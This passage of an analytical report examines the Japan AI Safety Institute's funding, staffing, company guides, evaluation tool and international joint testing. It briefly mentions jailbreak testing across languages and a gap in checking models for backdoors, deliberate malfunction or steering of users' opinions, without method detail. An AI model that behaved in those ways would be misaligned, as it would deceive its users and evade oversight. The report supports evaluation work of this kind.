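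Divided among 31 people, 8.8 billion yen is about 284 million yen each, far more than could be spent on their salaries by March 2027, so most of it probably has to go on computers, contractors and other research bodies. Contracting is reasonable when a public body cannot hire quickly, because it gets tools built sooner and J-AISI can keep using them. The British institute also funds outsiders. The Cabinet Office mentions a fund of about 3 billion yen for research on controlling AI, which the British institute set up with its Canadian counterpart. But the Cabinet Office said Japan's supplementary budget was meant to let J-AISI build its own tools and evaluate AI itself. If contractors do most of the technical work, much of the experience will stay with them.

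### Money that comes every year

J-AISI can buy a dataset with one-off money, but it needs regular funding to employ long-term staff. The initial budgets, which fund continuing work, contain much smaller sums, and it is unclear how much reaches J-AISI. The 600 million yen for fiscal 2025 covered AI safety and security across several ministries. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office requested a new item, apparently of 680 million yen, to help J-AISI and related bodies with the security of AI agents.

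That item does not appear in the Cabinet Office's summary of the initial budget for fiscal 2026. The summary lists 1.1 billion yen for AI governance, including about 800 million for research on the transparency and reliability of generative AI and about 100 million for studies under the AI Promotion Act. The government probably moved the J-AISI item into the supplementary budget. METI wrote in January that it was bringing forward the strengthening of J-AISI, and the security of AI agents is one of the two themes in its plan. If so, J-AISI got more money, and sooner, but has no item of its own in the initial budget for fiscal 2026.

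J-AISI may still have received regular money despite having no line in the summary, since someone must be paying its permanent staff. The summary leaves out programmes whose AI spending officials could not separate from the rest, and IPA's general operating grant may well be one of them. Still, the summary gives an idea of the government's priorities. AI governance accounts for about 0.2% of the 502.7 billion yen in AI spending, while a single METI project to develop AI models for robots and other machines gets 387.3 billion yen.

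An "operating grant" is normally the yearly payment that keeps a public agency running, but METI's plan uses the term for the supplementary money it passes to IPA. The operating grant for J-AISI in that plan is therefore a one-off payment, not the steady income the party wanted.

In August 2026, the Cabinet Office requested 174 billion yen for science, technology and innovation in fiscal 2027, up from 63.9 billion, but that heading is too broad to show what J-AISI would receive. The fiscal 2027 budget matters because METI's schedule for the supplementary money ends in March 2027, when J-AISI is supposed to reach 60 people. The increase to 100 is due over the following two years. The Cabinet Office recognised the problem and planned to study stable funding with METI, including the change in the law needed for joint oversight. J-AISI cannot safely offer permanent jobs on that basis.

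### Britain and the United States

When the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI had overwhelmingly fewer people and less money than its counterparts, it supported the claim with these figures:

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including concurrent posts | About 200 or more, 90 of them specialists | About 30 |
| Staff target | 60, then 100 | 300 | 80 |
| Money | 380 million yen | £100 million (about 20 billion yen) | $10 million (about 1.5 billion yen) |
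| Kind of money | Fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | Initial funding | Fiscal 2024 budget |
| Date of information | Not given | September 2025 | 2024 |

J-AISI has far fewer staff than its British counterpart. Britain's 90 specialists alone outnumber J-AISI's entire staff by almost three to one, and AISI Japan puts the British total at about 200. The British figures come from Japanese documents rather than from the British government, and they were at least six months old when the Cabinet Office used them, but they would have to be badly wrong for the gap to be small.

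The funding comparison is much weaker. On the Cabinet Office's figures, Britain had about 53 times as much as Japan. Using the 8.8 billion yen that the same document reports a few pages later, instead of the 380 million, lowers the ratio to a little over two. Neither ratio compares annual spending, because the £100 million was start-up money and the 8.8 billion yen is a one-off sum shared with AIST and contractors. Britain's arrangement is simpler. Its AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, so it does not depend on transfers between three separate bodies, as J-AISI does.

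The American figures do not support the claim about staff, since about 30 people is practically the same as Japan's 31. J-AISI's annual report, published a week earlier, puts the American staff at about 60. The two Japanese documents may describe different years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) called the American centre "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

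The American budget for fiscal 2024 is also a poor guide to how Japan compares now. It was about four times J-AISI's supplementary money for that year, but J-AISI now has 8.8 billion yen, almost six times the American figure. Money is not a good measure of capacity here, because J-AISI's funding grew this much within a year while its staff stayed at about 30.

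## What the institute has produced and what it cannot yet do

J-AISI has mostly produced guidance for companies. It has also released an open-source testing tool and taken part in joint tests with institutes abroad. But there seems to be no public record of J-AISI evaluating a named AI model on its own, before or after release. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the staff and equipment for this work.

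### Guides for companies

Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the English version of its annual report, lists these publications among others:

| Publication | Latest version listed | Contents | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to evaluation perspectives | March 2025 | What to check when judging whether an AI system is safe | Developers and providers |
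| Guide to red teaming | March 2025 | How to test a system by attacking it as an adversary would | Businesses that test AI systems |
| Known attacks on AI systems | March 2025 | A survey of attacks described in academic papers and elsewhere | Red teams and security researchers |
| Data quality guidebook | December 2025 | How to keep data reliable enough for AI | Organisations that manage data for AI |
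| Incident response book | January 2026 | How to limit the damage when an AI system fails | Companies along the AI supply chain |
| Chief AI officer guides | March 2026 | How to set up and run the post of chief AI officer | Executives and their staff |

Most of J-AISI's testing work starts from the guide to evaluation perspectives. The guide divides AI safety into ten topics, including harmful output, fairness, privacy and robustness. For each topic, it gives examples of risks and of evaluation items, which are questions a tester can answer about a particular system. The March 2025 revision added items for systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

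A hospital, for example, might want to check its appointment chatbot. Under privacy, one risk is that the chatbot will reveal a patient's details to someone else, so the evaluation item could be whether it withholds personal data from people with no right to it. The hospital would write some prompts that ask for the data outright, some from a user posing as a relative, and some that hide the request inside a harmless task. It would run them all and count the answers that leak data. If there were too many, it could limit the chatbot's access to patient records and run the test again.

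J-AISI found that turning the guides into specific test items, prompts and datasets took specialist knowledge and much trial and error, and that the difficulty discouraged companies from testing at all.

J-AISI made the red-teaming guide more practical by trying its method on a prototype AI system and attaching the detailed procedures and a report. The communications ministry's subcommittee on AI security adopted the survey of known attacks as reference material at its first meeting.

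The other three publications deal more with management than with testing. J-AISI also runs, together with METI, the study group that updates the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's main voluntary guidance on AI governance, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026.

### The open-source evaluation tool

In September 2025 J-AISI released a tool for applying the guides. It contains ready-made evaluation items and datasets and, according to the Cabinet Office, can automatically check whether an AI system gives out harmful information. Anyone can download the tool and its source code for free, and companies can adapt it to their own systems.

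A month later J-AISI set up a task force with about ten companies to find out where the tool did and did not meet their needs. About 100 people attended its public meeting in February 2026, in person or online. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) covers the first year's work. J-AISI planned to develop specific improvements from fiscal 2026. Companies are evidently interested, but J-AISI's annual report gives no figure for how many run the tool.

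J-AISI also started a project in October 2025 to build shared safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. In the project's first months, subcommittees worked on design principles and sample data.

### Working groups on healthcare and robotics

General guides cannot cover everything that might go wrong in a hospital or a factory. In March 2025 J-AISI created a working group, mainly of private organisations, to try out safety evaluation in real uses of AI. More than 30 organisations joined its four subgroups, which cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). Each subgroup chooses use cases, runs trials and reports on them. The subgroups also wrote guides for their fields, according to *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, the institute's summary of its work in fiscal 2025.

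J-AISI expects people to accept such guides more readily when experts from the field have written them. It also set up the group to promote the use of AI, and some of its output is publicity, such as a robotics video and an exhibit at a robot fair. The subgroups presented their results at two meetings, but the annual report includes no measurements from the trials.

The work on standards may last longer. J-AISI staff chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese industrial standards for AI, and they help run international committees on AI management and conformity assessment. Companies may eventually need to meet those standards to win contracts or certification, so J-AISI can influence their behaviour without any legal power of its own.

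### Joint testing with other institutes

J-AISI belongs to an international network that first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. J-AISI notes that the United States led the network's launch and Britain now coordinates it.

Joint testing is J-AISI's main technical contribution. In the network's second exercise, institutes from Japan, Singapore and other members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages and for some types of harm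 than others, and the AI grader was not always a reliable substitute for human reviewers.

This work is useful for a Japanese institute because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese, and an English-speaking tester could miss that. But the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, and the models were already public. A good result therefore does not prove that J-AISI could assess a new frontier model in the few weeks before its release.

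The Cabinet Office credits J-AISI with leading the network's joint-testing track. Singapore's institute hosts the detailed reports on the second and third exercises, so the two institutes probably share the lead.

J-AISI also takes part in Singapore's red-teaming challenge and brought Japanese security companies to the session in January 2026. It has given other countries a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, which comes close to the dataset sharing that ministers promised in Seoul. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026).

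### Access to restricted models

The memorandum of October 2025 gave J-AISI a formal link to Anthropic but did not promise access to unreleased models. J-AISI signed it on the day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi. She thanked the company for working with J-AISI, helping with the government's own use of AI and supporting start-ups, and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan. The government clearly wanted more from Anthropic than safety research. J-AISI's annual report, published five months later, records the signing but no joint tool, benchmark or test.

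Japan gained access to one restricted model in 2026. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in April but at first limited access because attackers could misuse its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reported on 2 June that the company had extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them. According to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026), the government wanted to use such models to strengthen its cyber defences.

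Using a model to find holes in one's own software is different from independently evaluating the model before its launch. It is also unclear whether J-AISI was among the government users. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US* reported in November that the government planned to ask American AI companies for early information about vulnerabilities. That would help Japan repair its systems but would not let J-AISI test the models.

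Britain has had much better access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of frontier model testing, which began in November 2023. That access came into doubt in September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get the two companies' new models.

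The reason was apparently political. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, an AFP story from October, cites media reports that the White House had asked the companies not to share models with Britain until American authorities had assessed them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the British institute would keep its early access. It had also received Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was withholding from the public over safety concerns.

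Britain nearly lost its access, so Japan cannot count on a memorandum alone. But Britain also has testing expertise to offer in return. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that most people he knew would name Britain as the leader in testing AI. In December 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party's committee wanted J-AISI to reach a similar position, with developers around the world commissioning it to evaluate frontier models before release. J-AISI would first have to show that it can carry out such evaluations.

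The institute could test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. Twenty-two days later the American centre, CAISI, published its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that both performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

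J-AISI's lack of access to unreleased models therefore doesn't explain why it has published no comparable evaluation. Its small size isn't a full explanation either, since the American centre is also small.

### The Cabinet Office's appraisal

In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI did not have the research staff or resources to build evaluation tools or assess AI by itself, while institutes abroad had dedicated test environments and computing power. The office concluded that J-AISI had therefore produced only guides for companies.

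J-AISI relied on other organizations for two products it released under its own name. The National Institute of Informatics made the Japanese-language dataset that J-AISI supplied to other countries, and NEC and other contractors built the evaluation tool.

J-AISI's annual report, published a week earlier, states that "we developed" the tool. Both accounts could be true if J-AISI decided what the tool should do and contractors wrote the software. In that case, J-AISI may need the contractors whenever it wants to change the tool.

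The most serious gap was in security. J-AISI did not analyse whether models might malfunction deliberately, try to steer their users' opinions or contain backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. These questions matter for any country that relies on foreign models. J-AISI had surveyed known attacks, collected incident reports and held four meetings with security experts, but none of this work shows whether a particular model has a backdoor.

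The Cabinet Office was arguing for more staff and money, so it had a reason to stress the institute's weaknesses. Its remark about producing only guides is too harsh, given the joint tests and the tool. But J-AISI's own report supports the main criticism, since it lists as future work both an environment for independent evaluation and tests of whether people could misuse frontier models.

### A hub by design

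J-AISI's defenders can reply that it was never meant to be a small copy of the British institute. Japan already has large public laboratories with AI researchers, and duplicating them would waste money. J-AISI could do more good by combining their work with that of companies and turning it into tests that everyone can use.

The Cabinet Office's plan describes this as a "Japan model" that combines three foreign approaches. Britain and the United States build up evaluation skills inside government, the EU relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source software and research communities. In Japan, government and industry would create benchmarks together, and the government would then use them to evaluate AI and carry out its policies.

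J-AISI could benefit from an evaluation platform being developed by one of its partners, the communications research institute NICT. According to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026), NICT and the companies Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet announced in October 2026 that they would put the new platform into practical use. It automatically and repeatedly tests generative AI with borderline questions, and the partners want it running in the next fiscal year. If J-AISI can use it, it may not need to build its own.

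This argument works only if J-AISI can get its partners to do the work it needs, and the same Cabinet Office paper criticized J-AISI for not directing them. If no laboratory happens to study backdoors, for example, J-AISI has nothing to pass on about them. During the consultations for the plan, someone also asked for a regular forum where the partner institutes could speak frankly. The institutes already had seats on J-AISI's steering committee, which had apparently not met that need.

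Giving J-AISI command over the laboratories would also have drawbacks. Another comment in the consultations stressed the value of keeping their research diverse, and a small institute is not necessarily the best judge of what RIKEN should study. The Cabinet Office proposed a milder remedy, in which J-AISI would map its partners' work, look for gaps and revise the partnership agreements if necessary. J-AISI can also pay for the research it needs under contract, which gives it some control over the result. The government plans to pay for AIST's research on robot safety in this way.

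The hub is a sensible design for a small institute, but it does not justify the lack of evaluations, because even the "Japan model" requires the government to be able to evaluate AI itself. J-AISI needs at least a few people who can run a difficult test, judge a contractor's work and notice when a result is wrong.

### Signs of real capacity

Published evaluations of named models would be the best evidence that J-AISI can evaluate models, because outside researchers could check the methods and compare the results with British and American ones. J-AISI's July 2026 overview lists none. It may have tested models confidentially for the government, but there is no public sign of this. Evaluating a popular open-weight model in Japanese would be a realistic start.

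J-AISI will also need the test environment and computing power that the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget is meant to help pay for. The Cabinet Office's roadmap calls for building that environment first and running the evaluations afterwards, in the period up to fiscal 2028. J-AISI does not appear to have announced that any of this equipment is in use.

Test results have already led to a modest change in guidance, when J-AISI revised its red-teaming guide after its trial on a prototype. It would be more significant if J-AISI found a flaw in a widely used product and the government then changed the AI Guidelines for Business, or a ministry changed how it used the product.

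The supplementary budget should produce more material soon, since everything in METI's January 2026 plan, from the guide for AI agents to the evaluation program, is due by March 2027. The benchmarks are meant to cover eight areas, including jailbreaks, security, agents and robotics. As of early December 2026, none of these items seems to have been announced as finished, and the existing open-source tool predates the funding. METI's targets are mostly numbers of products, which contractors could deliver on their own. The evaluation program will be the item most worth following, because J-AISI's own staff could run it on a model that people in Japan use and publish the results.
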